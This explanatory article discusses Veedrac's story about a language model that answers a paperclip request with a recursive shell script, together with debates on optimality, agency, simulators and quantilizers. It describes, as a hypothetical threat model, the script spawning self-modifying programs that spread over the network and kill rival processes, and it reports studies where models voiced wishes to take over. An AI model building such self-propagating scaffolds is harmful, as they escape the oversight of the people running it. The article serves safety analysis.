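# "Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth": whether AI can be dangerous without being an agent

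## The story and the debate that prompted it

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* is a short story about the dangers of AI, followed by its author's commentary. A writer using the name Veedrac published it in early April 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI safety takes place. In the story, someone asks a language model for a better way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. A language model is a program trained to predict text, which lets it answer questions and write code. The model in the story has no goals of its own, but it replies with a script a few lines long that, when run, would start a process that collects ideas for getting paperclips, obtains programs to carry them out, and runs those programs.

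The script is a crude agent, meaning a system that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal, adjusting to what happens. Veedrac argues that agents are only the means of doing harm, and that the danger comes from optimality, which is roughly how close an answer comes to the best possible one.

LessWrong's users vote each year on older posts. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024), 168 of the 5,330 posts from 2022 reached the final vote, in which 333 people took part. The story came 23rd, listed as number 22 because the list starts at 0. Voters rated the story highly, but opinions in the comments varied more. One commenter would use it to explain AI takeover to people who reject the classic scenarios, while another thought it read more like a story than an argument.

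### Tools, oracles and agents

Those classic scenarios are mostly about agents, and they rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same means are useful for many different goals. An agent with almost any goal would then have some reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. In the standard example, a sufficiently capable AI whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would have a use for all the matter it could reach, including the matter in people.

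One obvious response is to avoid building agents. A tool AI does a task or gives advice on request and does not pursue goals in the world. A chess engine is a tool in this sense, and getting stronger at chess does not make it start doing other tasks, such as driving. An oracle is a tool AI that only answers questions.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, explored a version of this response in a September 2021 text chat with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI much smarter than people would by default kill everyone. Yudkowsky's institute published the transcript that November. Ngo asked Yudkowsky to imagine a system that takes a situation and a goal and outputs a plan for getting from one to the other. Given a hypothetical situation, the system would output a plan that would work if somebody were in that situation and followed it, but the system would not seem to be trying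 to bring anything about. This seemed different to Ngo from an agent pursuing goals in the situation it is really in.

Yudkowsky accepted that the idea of such a planner was coherent and that it might be somewhat less dangerous, but he doubted that training would reliably produce one. Natural selection rewarded reproductive fitness but produced animals that do not explicitly aim at it. Training on hypothetical problems could likewise produce a system that did not care only about hypothetical problems. He added that even a planner of exactly the right kind would plan for the real world, with no internal change, if someone described the real world to it as another hypothetical.

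Nate Soares, who was moderating, pointed out that some readers would still see a difference between describing a plan that would work and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a difference but said the planner was "one line of outer shell command away from being a Big Scary Thing". A shell is a program that lets a user control a computer by typing commands, so that one line would carry out the planner's output.

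Ngo replied that people could perhaps train a system that gives only short, high-level plans, and that puts nearly all its effort into the problem and hardly any into manipulating whoever carries the plan out. Yudkowsky did not think brevity helped much. He said he could easily write a program that printed an instruction to save the world, and it would be perfectly safe because coming up with that plan takes no work. He thought the danger lay in the great deal of work it takes to find a plan that people could not have found for themselves. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, another response to the debate, recounts a conversation that reaches the same conclusion. One speaker says the problem lies in "the actual raw difficulty of the search", and that it is a mistake to place it in the AI that decides and acts. On this view, an oracle that only outputs plans has the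 problem too.

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the dialogue in January 2022 and used a thought experiment to make sense of the shell-command remark. He imagined asking an infinitely good text predictor to continue a document about what a malevolent superintelligent agent did in our present situation. To continue it correctly, the predictor would have to predict every move the agent would make, so it would have to contain an accurate model of that agent. That model would lack only a connection to some means of acting. Alexander found this less bad than many scenarios because the predictor is not trying to make that connection, but he took Yudkowsky to fear that training might make it by accident.

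In a parenthesis in the review, Alexander explained that both debaters were using "consequentialist" to mean "agent-like". (In moral philosophy, a consequentialist is someone who judges acts by their results.) Veedrac wrote the story after reading that parenthesis, more to explain something than to criticize. If the two words mean the same thing, a system cannot take account of the consequences of its answers without being an agent. The model in the story is meant to be a system that does.

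### A model with six safeguards

Veedrac tells the story in the second person. "You" have built a GPT, the kind of language model OpenAI made famous, and it has better intuition than any human who ever lived. You have also read the arguments about AI safety and have six reasons to think they do not apply.

- It has no wants. Training made it answer as well as it can, and never rewarded it for gathering resources or for becoming better at answering later.
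- It does not plan. It has no memory from one run to the next, and a single pass through its network is worth perhaps ten seconds of coherent human thought.
- It is no unfathomable superintelligence. Whatever it works out in one run is gone by the next, so its ideas never pile up into something that people could not sanely check.
- It is not grounded in reality. It learned from fact and fiction alike, has no conception of itself as a particular thing in the world, and has no preference for acting on the real world over an invented one.
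- Its knowledge is not encyclopedic. It lacks the date, the name of its employer and the layout of any given factory, so a disastrous plan would go wrong in the details.
- It is not robust. Inside is a pile of specialized tricks and memorized material, with no compact general reasoner that would get stronger if somebody ran it for longer.

Veedrac pauses the story here and asks readers which of these fail, if any. The question reflects Veedrac's complaint that people worried about limited models rarely describe a specific failure, while people who think only stronger models are dangerous rarely say how strong they would have to be.

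One commenter, who had read only that far, took up the invitation and argued that although the model may have no wants, the characters whose words it predicts do, and that predicting text includes predicting plans. The commenter added that the model's time span isn't limited to ten seconds, because it can write intermediate thoughts into its own text and read them back on the next pass. Veedrac replied that the model would also have to use this ability, and that training strongly discourages it from repeating things to itself where ordinary text would not. But Veedrac thought the commenter was looking in the right direction, since most of the points the commenter disputed stop being true later in the story, when the script sets up an agent that has wants, makes plans and gets around the limits on its memory.

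A different commenter objected to the premise, arguing that anyone whose safety case consists of a model's deficiencies is already doing something very wrong, because a much larger version would foreseeably be unsafe. Veedrac had offered the model as a "test dummy" for trying out concrete claims, and had never meant to recommend it as safe. Veedrac also disputed that size was the only issue, since most of the six limits are differences of kind that training builds into the model.

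### Two questions about paperclips

For a few days the model is a delight to use, and it even helps you decide what to build next. Then you want lots of paperclips by tomorrow. You write a prompt that begins by introducing a conversation with a smart, helpful, concise and truthful language model, and you ask for the best way to get them. The model tells you to buy them online and names two websites. That would surely work, but it is obvious and you would like something more creative, so you ask for a better way. This time the model tells you to run a shell script.

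The script first gives a short name to the command that calls the model, `./query-model`. It then stores text to put at the head of every request, stating that the request belongs to a script for getting the most paperclips by tomorrow and that the model can be queried recursively, with the command for doing so. Next, the script sends the model a request for ideas, one per line. A loop sends each idea to a fresh instance of the model with a request for code to implement it. Finally, `eval` executes whatever code comes back, without anyone having looked at it. This is roughly the line of shell command that Yudkowsky had talked about. Ordinary code that calls a language model repeatedly and acts on its outputs is now called a scaffold.

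The stored passage matters because it gives every later instance both the goal and the means of calling more instances.

The model made up the command name, which Veedrac calls "a realistic fabrication". It has no information about how anyone runs it, and only the first line of the prompt indicates that it is a language model. On a computer with no command of that name, the script would fail at its first request. The printed version also has a typo. It stores each idea as SUGGESTION but looks it up as SUGESTION, which a shell would normally treat as blank. Someone would have to fix both problems before the script could work.

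In Veedrac's account, a model can produce such an answer without any hidden motive or wish to become an agent. It only has to have learned that current language models can write simple programs to act on ideas from a list, and to estimate that this would be an effective way to act on them.

### If the user had run it

Veedrac then asks what would have happened if you had run the script, and imagines three outcomes. First, it might crash, because programs break on bad assumptions and errors in the small programs can stop the whole list of tasks. A lot has to go right for the script to keep running. Second, it might be a nuisance, sending emails and making purchases, some of which would produce paperclips.

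The remaining outcome is growth. One instance of the model, given the stored passage, infers that it is part of an agent that should be coordinated but is not. It therefore suggests a task about the process itself, such as measuring the time left and passing that on to later tasks. The running script cannot be changed, so the instance implementing the suggestion writes a new version that later instances can modify. The new version prompts the model for improvements to itself, the improved versions prompt it for more, and the programs spread to other machines on the local network using commands found in the shell's history.

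At this stage the process is wasteful. Many of the programs duplicate one another, and the underlying model is no smarter than before. Then one branch starts to record its offspring's outputs in a database. It uses prompts to summarize and criticize the collected results, and becomes far better coordinated than the other branches. It shuts them down but keeps copies of their programs so it can check later that it is preserving their intent.

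A commenter could not see how that last move was possible, because in a tree of programs a parent sees its children's outputs but nothing gives a branch control over its siblings. Veedrac answered that these are just programs running on a computer with the same permissions, not a formal tree. By default, any of them can list the others and stop them with an ordinary kill command. An instance might well do this while checking the running processes for redundant work. Veedrac expected that a system that got further would start limiting the permissions of some of its processes to make itself less fragile.

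Another commenter was confused by an earlier step, where an instance realizes it is part of an agent, because Veedrac had said that the model has no conception of itself. Veedrac replied that the prompt can supply one. If a prompt describes a tree of calls to a language model, states the goal and asks which tasks would best advance it, a sensible continuation has to take all that into account, whether or not the model "believes" any of it. This works well for the later instances, because earlier ones wrote their prompts. The first instance to realize it is part of an agent has only the passage about paperclips and recursive queries to go on. Veedrac introduces the whole sequence with a "maybe" and doesn't give a probability for it. The only thing that improves its odds is that one surviving branch is enough.

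The model never changes during this. The system is, in Veedrac's words, "evolving around the model", and nobody trained the model to build it. Veedrac compares this with human history. Evolution gave mammals an urge to raise their young but no knowledge of genes. Humans, acting for their own reasons, then built societies that have spread human genes much further than evolution alone could have.

But in the story none of this happens. You read the script, work out what each part does, and find nothing that takes an ulterior motive or a master plan to explain. You still won't let a program try arbitrary strategies for you, since it might send thousands of emails or place a dozen Amazon orders. Saying no is easy because nothing in the model is working to change your mind, and Veedrac admits one could count this in favor of systems that are not agents. You follow the model's first piece of advice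 instead, go on to the next task, and hardly think about the script again.

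## Optimality and agency: whether one can exist without the other

The story depends on a model that gives extremely good answers and is not an agent. Whether that is possible depends on what "optimality" and "agent" mean, and commenters on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* questioned Veedrac about both. Veedrac replied that optimality is closeness to the best possible answer, and that things that are not agents can have plenty of it. Veedrac's examples included a nuclear weapon, which is very good at what it is for, and a best-fit line on a chart, which is as optimal as a line can be. Such things, Veedrac wrote, "do not do optimisation, they just are". Some person or program searched for the slope and height that bring the line closest to the points, but the line itself doesn't search for anything.

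Optimality is a property of a result, while optimization is a process that produces results. Veedrac locates optimization in training, which adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions are good, and in the many programs that would follow if somebody ran the script. The model itself is supposed to be like the best-fit line, good because of a search that has already finished.

### Counting optimization in bits

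*Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008), written long before the story, proposes a way to measure optimization. It starts with a set of possible outcomes, a way of counting or weighting them, and a ranking from worst to best. The number of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one a process reached, divided by the total, is the chance that a random pick would have done at least as well. The optimization power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that chance.

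Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and a process reaches the best one. A random pick would do as well one time in 1,024, and log2(1,024) = 10, so the process exerted 10 bits of optimization. If it had reached only the fourth best, four outcomes would be at least as good, so the chance would be 1 in 256, or 8 bits. Each extra bit halves the chance that a random pick would do as well, and at 20 bits that chance is about one in a million.

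*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which reviews several measures of optimization, assumes a default distribution, the probabilities of the outcomes if nobody acts or if somebody takes a standard action. With a different default, the same outcome can be worth a different number of bits. The number of bits also doesn't account for the resources used, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the "best" method would then usually be to try every possibility. Yudkowsky suggests in the post dividing by the resources used to get a measure of intelligence, which he regards as efficient optimization.

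This calculation needs a ranking of outcomes, but the person doing the measuring can supply it, so the system being measured doesn't have to want anything. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which has no preferences. Hardly any of the ways to arrange that many atoms would make a working car, so the Corolla is highly optimized by a driver's ranking. It isn't optimal, since faster, safer and more economical cars are possible.

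If the ranking can be chosen freely, even pure luck can look like optimization. If someone tosses a coin 30 times and then ranks the resulting sequence above all others, that sequence scores 30 bits. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky addresses this by requiring that the supposed goals help predict what happens next, and that no simpler description can do the same. If a coin always lands heads, for example, we can predict the next toss from that fact without attributing a goal to the coin.

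A high score is not always evidence of an optimizer either. A commenter on that post imagined knowing in advance that any optimizer at work would reach at least 100 bits. Chance produces a 10-bit outcome or better only once in 1,024 tries, but an optimizer would never score as low as 10 bits, so a 10-bit outcome would be evidence that no optimizer was at work.

### The dog and the bomb

Agency is harder to measure. *Decomposing Agency* calls it a slippery concept with no accepted formal definition, and considers the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that something is an agent if treating it as having beliefs and desires makes it easier to predict, which would include both cats and countries. Yudkowsky's test for optimization is very similar. A person playing chess against the computer Deep Blue will find it much easier to predict that Deep Blue will win than to predict its moves, so it is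 useful to think of Deep Blue as optimizing. Anyone who uses this kind of test for both agency and optimization will have trouble imagining optimization without agency.

Veedrac uses "agency" more narrowly, to mean wanting a plan carried out and carrying it out. Agency in this sense is "a way to actualize power, rather than a source of it". An agent that isn't strongly optimized for anything else is no more dangerous than your dog, which has goals and acts on them. Something strongly optimized can put you very close to danger even if it is not an agent. This is why Veedrac made the agent in the story as simple as possible. A few lines of shell script contribute no intelligence of their own, so any power the whole system has must come from the model.

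The dog is a slightly awkward example of agency without much optimality. Natural selection has been optimizing dogs and their ancestors for hundreds of millions of years, and by Yudkowsky's measure a living dog is a far smaller target than a Corolla. But dogs lack the ability to find very good answers to a wide range of problems. That must be the kind of optimality Veedrac has in mind, and it is narrower than the definition that covers bombs and lines on charts. The bomb and the dog show that an object can have either optimality or agency with little of the other, but not that a system could solve hard, open-ended problems without any agency, which the story requires.

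### Whether agency is "orthogonal to optimization power"

The sharpest dispute in the comments was over whether agency is orthogonal to optimization power, meaning that a system can have any amount of one with any amount of the other. The claim came from a reader's summary of the story. Veedrac hadn't used the phrase, but called the summary a reasonable takeaway. Another commenter called the claim clearly false on any reasonable definitions, and thought it made sense only at a level of abstraction too high to be useful.

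Veedrac conceded that being able to interact with a thing usually helps you optimize it, but thought that working out the steps of a plan was a separate skill from executing them or wanting them executed. The critic answered that "you have to think while you're executing plans", and that it is misleading to imagine a finished plan to which agency is added at the end. The critic also said that Yudkowsky's remark about a single line of shell command might be true in the limit but confuses people about realistic systems.

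Veedrac replied that the story has no finished plan either. The model produces one step at a time when asked, and each request can include what has happened so far. Optimization power in this sense is the ability to produce good next steps given past observations, which differs from being the agent that takes them.

The exchange did not settle the question. Veedrac thought the criticism bore little resemblance to the story's intended point, and asked the critic not to disparage its author's motives. The critic admitted to not having read the post very carefully and apologized for seeming to doubt those motives, but thought the concerns still applied to Veedrac's restated position.

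A guessing game shows what each of them got right. Suppose you have ten guesses to find a number from 1 to 1,000. If you hear "higher" or "lower" after each guess, you can always find it by halving the range each time. If you have to write down all ten guesses in advance, your chance is 1%. Nearly all the success comes from thinking between steps, as the critic said. But you don't have to deliver the guesses yourself, or care whether they get delivered. A friend who knows nothing about the method could carry them to another room and bring back the answers.

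So "orthogonal" is too strong. If we judge systems by the outcomes they reach, cutting one off from feedback will make it much weaker at most hard tasks, and a system that acts and observes will tend to have more optimization power. Still, the part of a system that chooses good steps can be separate from the part that takes them, and it need not aim to have them taken. This weaker claim is enough for the story, in which the shell takes the steps. But the separation is less comforting than it sounds, because the guesser and the friend together already behave like an agent.

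### Coherent optimizers and "general optimality"

A different commenter understood Yudkowsky to mean that optimality and agency are the same thing, and that agency is "just coherent optimization". A system is coherent, roughly, if its choices fit together as the pursuit of one consistent set of goals. A system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is not coherent, and Yudkowsky wrote that a process going round such a cycle is not optimizing. On this reading, the story is about a somewhat coherent optimizer that finds a fully coherent one by accident. The second need not inherit the goals of the first, which may have been too incoherent to have any.

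Veedrac answered with the example of a best-fit line, which is optimal but does no optimizing. Veedrac also quoted a passage in which Yudkowsky doubted that training on human text would teach a model the deep patterns behind science and engineering. Yudkowsky wrote that people had a gradual path to those patterns, from mammals' spatial reasoning through the chipping of flint handaxes. Veedrac read the passage as distinguishing something optimized to be good at a task from something that does the optimizing, and had designed the story's model to have no coherent optimizing loop inside it.

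That answers the claim about optimality, but it relies on a stipulation. If a real model had to search through possible plans and compare their results to find answers as good as the script, the commenter's version would describe it better, and some of the danger would come from a weak agent that was there from the start.

There may also be no sharp line between optimality and agency. In *Agency is not a natural kind*, SJ Beard (2026) argues that people use the concept of agency to summarize many facts about how a system makes decisions, and that the concept can mislead them when they apply it to AI. When a commenter brought up Veedrac's story, Beard agreed that strong optimizers might doom us, though not because of their agency as such. But Beard thought pure optimization was very rare outside the basic laws of physics, because larger systems that attempt it tend to collapse, and saw no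 need to build it. The commenter replied that people who don't care about safety may build strongly goal-directed AI anyway, because it can be profitable, for example in running companies.

The other objection was to Veedrac's statement that training had given the model "a small sliver of general optimality". A commenter called general optimality a fake concept, because no program can compress every book in the Library of Babel, the imaginary library that contains every possible book. For example, there are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can give each of the eight its own shorter code. The no-free-lunch theorems are a related result about learning and search, that no method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight.

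One commenter replied that generality and optimality are both useful scales, that a system can improve on both at once, and that anyone who thinks the theorems rule this out misunderstands them. The objector then narrowed the claim, saying that "general optimality" could be a useful term for a model predicting the kind of text found on the Internet, but not for reasoning about a search through all possible designs. The answer was that the theorems are true but empty, because they matter only if none of your observations are related to one another or to anything you do.

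The reply seems right about our world, where many different problems involve the same physics and arithmetic. But the theorems don't settle whether a model that is very good at predicting Internet text would also be good at designing things nobody has written about, so this part of the objection remains and has to be resolved with evidence.

### Simulators and simulacra

Two of the commenters' questions were how the model can predict characters who want things if it wants nothing itself, and why a text predictor would model a mind at all. In September 2022, five months after the story, the pseudonymous writer janus, who had been working at the AI safety company Conjecture, published a long essay that cites the story and offers terms for answering both questions.

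A language model outputs probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Ordinary software uses those probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Janus called a model used this way a simulator and compared it to the laws of physics. The things that appear in the text, such as people, arguments or storms, are simulacra. The laws of physics govern everything a student does in an exam, but a failing grade is evidence only about the student. Janus thought people confused a simulacrum with the simulator when they took one answer from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as showing what the model itself knew or wanted.

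Janus's prediction orthogonality thesis is that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, and with any level of skill up to a limit set by the model's own power. There is no lower limit, since a good predictor can also predict a bad chess player. The thesis follows from an older one, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and the assumption that agents can be predicted. It means the simulated agents can have goals that the model's training never aimed at, but it doesn't imply that agency and optimization power are independent.

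Prediction training does not push a model to act like an agent whose only goal is predicting text, because it compares each prediction with text that already exists, and the model's outputs have no consequences for it to learn from. Janus argued that an agent with that goal would have reasons to make its text easier to predict and to stop people from switching it off.

An example in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) helps with the first question. A version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained only to predict text was asked to continue a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the continuation, David has secretly been after the same job and gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the network has to model what both characters want and what Linda doesn't know, but it doesn't have to want the job itself.

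The example also partly answers the second question, because predicting what people will write is easier if you can work out what they know and want. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) traces this idea to Andreas (2022), who argued that models trained on human text learn to model the agents who produced it, and that a prompt selects a particular one. A year later, Shanahan and colleagues argued that much of a model's apparent goal-directedness comes from this kind of role-play. Veedrac uses the same idea to explain how an instance could realize that it is part of an agent.

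In these terms, the paperclip script comes from a simulacrum, the smart and helpful language model introduced in the first line of the prompt. That character would know it could use a script, so a good prediction of its answer might include one. If somebody then runs the character's script, it becomes a process with access to a real computer.

The simulator view therefore does not guarantee safety. In *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, Luke Marks (2024) models simulators mathematically. In his model, the simulator is not a single persistent agent, and its simulacra need not be agents or even optimizers. But he thinks a simulacrum that does optimize might try to get more of the simulator's capacity for itself. This is the usual instrumental convergence argument, applied to a simulated character instead of the model.

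### Whether the simulator view fits today's models

One criticism is that the view adds little to saying that a model predicts which token would come next in its training data. A critic on LessWrong thought it more useful to ask what is in the data than to talk about simulating the world. A defender answered that the view was mainly valuable for correcting people who treated GPT-3 as a traditional rational agent, and that it draws attention to the relevant fact that many different agents wrote the data.

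A more serious problem is that developers no longer train models only to predict. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well or complete a task, and so can lead it to favor outputs for their consequences. The model in the story had very little further training, which left most of its internal numbers unchanged, so it is a much purer simulator than a current assistant. A group writing on LessWrong in 2025 put game-playing systems like AlphaZero, which learn by reinforcement, at the agent end of a scale, purely predictive models at the simulator end, and current assistants in between as an entangled mix. They expected a simulator to produce characters with independent goals and an agent to have a single coherent goal, a difference that should be measurable. But commenters pointed out that people are agents most of the time, so a faithful simulation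 of a person will often behave like a real agent.

Current models can play different characters. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents with assigned personas wrote 145,090 posts and comments. A simple classifier, using only words and short runs of letters, correctly identified which of 43 personas had written a text 32.6% of the time, against 2.3% for guessing. It also did far better than chance among texts written by the same model. This rules out a single voice behind every persona, but the personas could still share the same underlying goals, because the classifier could succeed just from the topics each persona favors.

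Marks and colleagues try to extend the simulator view to fully trained assistants. They suggest that prediction training teaches a model many personas, and that later training mostly refines one of them, the Assistant. Part of their evidence comes from earlier experiments in which models trained to write insecure code that the prompts hadn't requested began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. The same training did not have this broad effect when the prompts asked for insecure code. This makes sense if the model is learning what sort of character the Assistant is, since writing insecure code on request is not a sign of malice.

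They also began a reply for Claude Opus 4 that mentioned being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and left the goal for Claude to fill in. Claude wrote "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that Claude's training had rewarded such a goal, and think the answer came from well-known stories about AI. The opening already implied that Claude had a secret goal, so the answer is better evidence that Claude can play a part than that it has the goal.

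They cannot say whether the Assistant is the only agent there. On one view, the network is like an operating system that just runs a simulation in which the Assistant is a person, and Veedrac's separation between a model without wants and the agents it produces still holds. On the other, the network is like a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask for its own reasons. In that case the network has wants, and the story's first safeguard has failed before the model receives any request.

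## Why strongly optimized answers might be dangerous in themselves

Veedrac's claim is that a system can be dangerous because its answers are good, whatever it wants. The story doesn't set the argument out in steps, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Training a model for general skill puts very good answers within its reach, even for requests nobody foresaw.
2. When a request leaves a lot of freedom, the best answers push the world far from its normal state.
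3. Such answers draw on capabilities that can affect almost anything, and these are usually agents.
4. Someone will act on some of the answers.

### Good answers that nobody trained for

Training made the model in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* good at predicting more or less random pieces of text, and its ability to write the paperclip script was a side effect. Veedrac's comparison with evolution applies here too, since it did not select human brains for skill at nuclear physics. People got good at physics and biology for reasons other than causing extinction, and this brought them close to nuclear war and engineered viruses. As Veedrac points out, terrorists did not discover DNA as part of a long plot.

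So selection for one thing can produce great skill at another. But this is weaker evidence about a text predictor, which has to find its answer almost at once rather than over thousands of generations.

A predictor's training also pushes it toward ordinary answers, because it rewards likely text rather than the best text. The model's first reply, to buy the paperclips online, is what most people would say. Even a smart, helpful character asked for a better way would probably suggest an office supply store. Veedrac admits that nothing optimized the model to give answers so much better than the ones it learned from. The story assumes that the model gives such answers but doesn't explain how it could.

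Reinforcement learning weakens this objection, because it rewards answers that work whether or not a person would have written them. Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, where there is no human answer to copy. Mathematics is well suited to this kind of training, because a developer can check a proof far more easily than a plan for the real world.

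### A plank, a dumpling and a baseball

A commenter on the story thought most extremely optimized outputs were harmless. For example, measuring a plank to the nearest atom might require dangerous capabilities, but the output is a number on paper. The commenter concluded that the danger comes from the process of optimizing rather than from what it produces.

Veedrac agreed that the number is safe, but for a different reason. A few digits leave little room for anything to go wrong. The same is true of Newton–Raphson, a method that solves equations by repeatedly improving a guess. To find the square root of 2, you replace each guess x with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, you get 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216, which is within about two millionths of the answer. This is very efficient optimization, but it can only pick a number. If you ask instead for the shortest program that would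 get the plank measured, the answer could be any program, and running it could have many different effects.

Veedrac's argument requires the answers themselves to be dangerous. The model in the story did its searching during training, when Veedrac assumes it could hurt nobody, so if only the act of optimizing were dangerous, its answers would be safe. Veedrac attributes the danger to the breadth of the domain, meaning the range of things an answer can be. The commenter still has a point, because an answer can be dangerous by starting a new round of optimizing when somebody uses it, as the script does.

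Veedrac acknowledged that some physical targets are harmless too, such as a dumpling that weighs exactly 1 kg, but thought a baseball sufficiently optimized for speed would end the world. At 90% of the speed of light, a 145-gram baseball would have about as much energy as four megatons of TNT, and its energy grows without limit as it gets closer to the speed of light.

A commenter tried to explain why strongly optimized answers should be dangerous in general. Human life depends on a huge number of conditions staying within narrow ranges, and nobody has optimized the world very hard for anything. The commenter argued that a world that scores perfectly on some measure would be like a random draw from all the ways the Earth could be, most of which would kill us. The commenter applied this even to exact targets, such as keeping the oxygen in the air at precisely 21.456%.

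That goes too far, because someone making a dumpling starts from the world as it is and changes only what the dumpling needs, rather than picking an outcome at random. The argument works better for quantities with no natural stopping point, such as speed or the number of paperclips, because using more of the world always brings some further gain. It would apply to the dumpling only if someone demanded the highest possible probability that it weighs 1 kg, since building another scale to check the weight could always raise that probability slightly.

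The danger therefore depends largely on whether a process searches for the best answer or stops at a very good one. Buying paperclips online is a very good answer, and it leaves the world as it was. A process that stops at answers like that may never reach the dangerous ones.

### Wishes, siren worlds and random plans

Veedrac calls the story largely the same intuition pump as Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", which imagines a machine that keeps resetting time until an outcome you specify comes about. Your mother is inside a burning building, so you specify that she should end up far away from it, and the building explodes and throws her far away. This happens because the machine selects futures by a rule that leaves out nearly everything you care about, not because it has any ill will. The main difference Veedrac sees is that Yudkowsky was writing about search, while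 the model in the story doesn't search through futures when it answers.

Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) explains why inspecting a result before accepting it could fail to keep us safe. Armstrong first imagines an evil AI that can only design future worlds for people to inspect. It would design a siren world, which seems irresistible but hides terrible suffering in details too complicated for anyone to check. Siren worlds are possible even without the evil AI, so an unlimited search for the world that people would rate highest might still find one. Armstrong was also worried about marketing worlds, which conceal no special evil but in which everything goes toward impressing the inspector. A really good world would tend to be rated lower than these, because its happy people wouldn't spend all their time showing that they were happy.

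A commenter objected that nobody can search through universes, and couldn't see the threat from "a siren that can't sing to me". The reply was that we might one day ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its choice and then approve or reject that choice. Developers already do something a little like this when they train models on people's ratings, which reward answers for seeming good.

In April 2023 Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, made a more sweeping claim. He imagined picking a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down that would achieve something far beyond current human ability, such as running a simulated human brain at high speed, with shorter plans more likely to be picked. He argued that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone, because plans that gather resources and remove threats are more likely to succeed, whatever they are for. On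 this view, instrumental convergence is a property of plans, regardless of what sort of system finds them. This is a reason to believe Veedrac's second and third premises, and the story mostly leaves it out.

But real systems don't pick plans at random. The AI researcher Quintin Pope replied that you can describe any way of making plans, including the human way, as random sampling with some set of biases, so the conclusion depends entirely on the biases. He added that networks trained on human writing pick up at least some human biases. Bensinger had already granted that random sampling is a poor approximation of machine learning. His point was that we trust clever plans because they have always come from people, who have a great deal in common, and that AI won't share all of it. That seems right, but then the argument depends on how different AI's plans will be, which we can't learn from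 the thought experiment.

### Choosing from the top one percent

Armstrong's remedy was to search less hard. If you pick at random from all the worlds you would call acceptable, you will probably get a decent one, because siren and marketing worlds are rare. You could also consider only the futures that follow from a small set of important yes-or-no decisions. With 25 decisions, there are 2^25 futures, or about 33.6 million, which is probably too few to include a marketing world.

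Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, turned a similar idea into a guarantee. Her "quantilizer" starts with a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those people would come up with. It ranks them by how well they would achieve the goal and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. Each plan in this top group becomes 1/q times as likely as before, so expected harm is at most 1/q times its ordinary level, even if every harmful plan is in the group. If one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous and q is 0.01, the risk of disaster is at most one in 10,000.

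The guarantee is useful only for modest improvements. Picking from the top 1% applies at least 6.6 bits of optimization by Yudkowsky's measure. If a plan is so good that people would find one like it only once in a billion tries, q has to be about a billionth to select for it. The upper bound on the risk is then 1/q times one in a million, or 1,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The risk also adds up with repeated use. At one in 10,000 per use, 10,000 independent uses would give a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

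Taylor's approach makes sense if the ranking is only roughly right, because choosing the highest-ranked plans would then select for the ranking's mistakes. This is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarizes recent proofs about when the law applies. A plan's score can be treated as its true value plus an error. If extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, choosing higher scores keeps helping. As extreme errors become relatively more common, the benefit shrinks to nothing, and in the worst cases the true value falls as the score rises.

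Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and they want a limit on how far developers optimize it. But the proofs cover only particular families of distributions, and they acknowledge that nobody can measure the relevant errors when the goal is what people really want. The proofs establish that strong optimization can backfire, but not how often it does.

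### What the best answers would use

Veedrac expects strongly optimized answers to rely on agents, because few other things can do so much in so many situations, and varies the story to show how hard they are to avoid. Suppose you forbid the model to call itself. Its answer is to get another model and ask that one for the shell code. So you ask only for advice on building a paperclip factory. Its advice leads you to invent nanotechnology that can copy itself. You control it, but it would kill everyone if someone sent it the wrong string of bits. You then work only on technologies that already exist. You end up with much better computers, and somebody else uses them to build an AI that kills everyone.

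The second model strengthens the argument, because it shows that banning one method achieves little when the next-best answer is almost the same. The factory and computer examples add less, because a brilliant team of human engineers could cause either disaster without any AI, and each disaster requires someone to act recklessly or maliciously at the end. These examples show that powerful technology is dangerous even if you wanted it for harmless reasons, which was already clear from nuclear physics. Strong optimization would bring such technologies sooner and with less warning. Veedrac aimed only to show that the danger need not come from a model acting of its own accord.

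The essay *Agents are dangerous* argues instead that agents are more dangerous than optimization alone. An agent that searches for ways to reach its goals can aim at anything its model of the world can represent. If that model comes to include the agent itself, the agent may work out that a different design would serve its goals better and then change itself, which a best-fit line can't do.

The story supports the view that the agent is a source of power, and not just a way to use the power the model already had. The language model never gets smarter, but the swarm of programs around it becomes far more effective once one branch starts keeping records and criticizing its results, and all of that improvement comes from the agent.

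### How far power helps with everything

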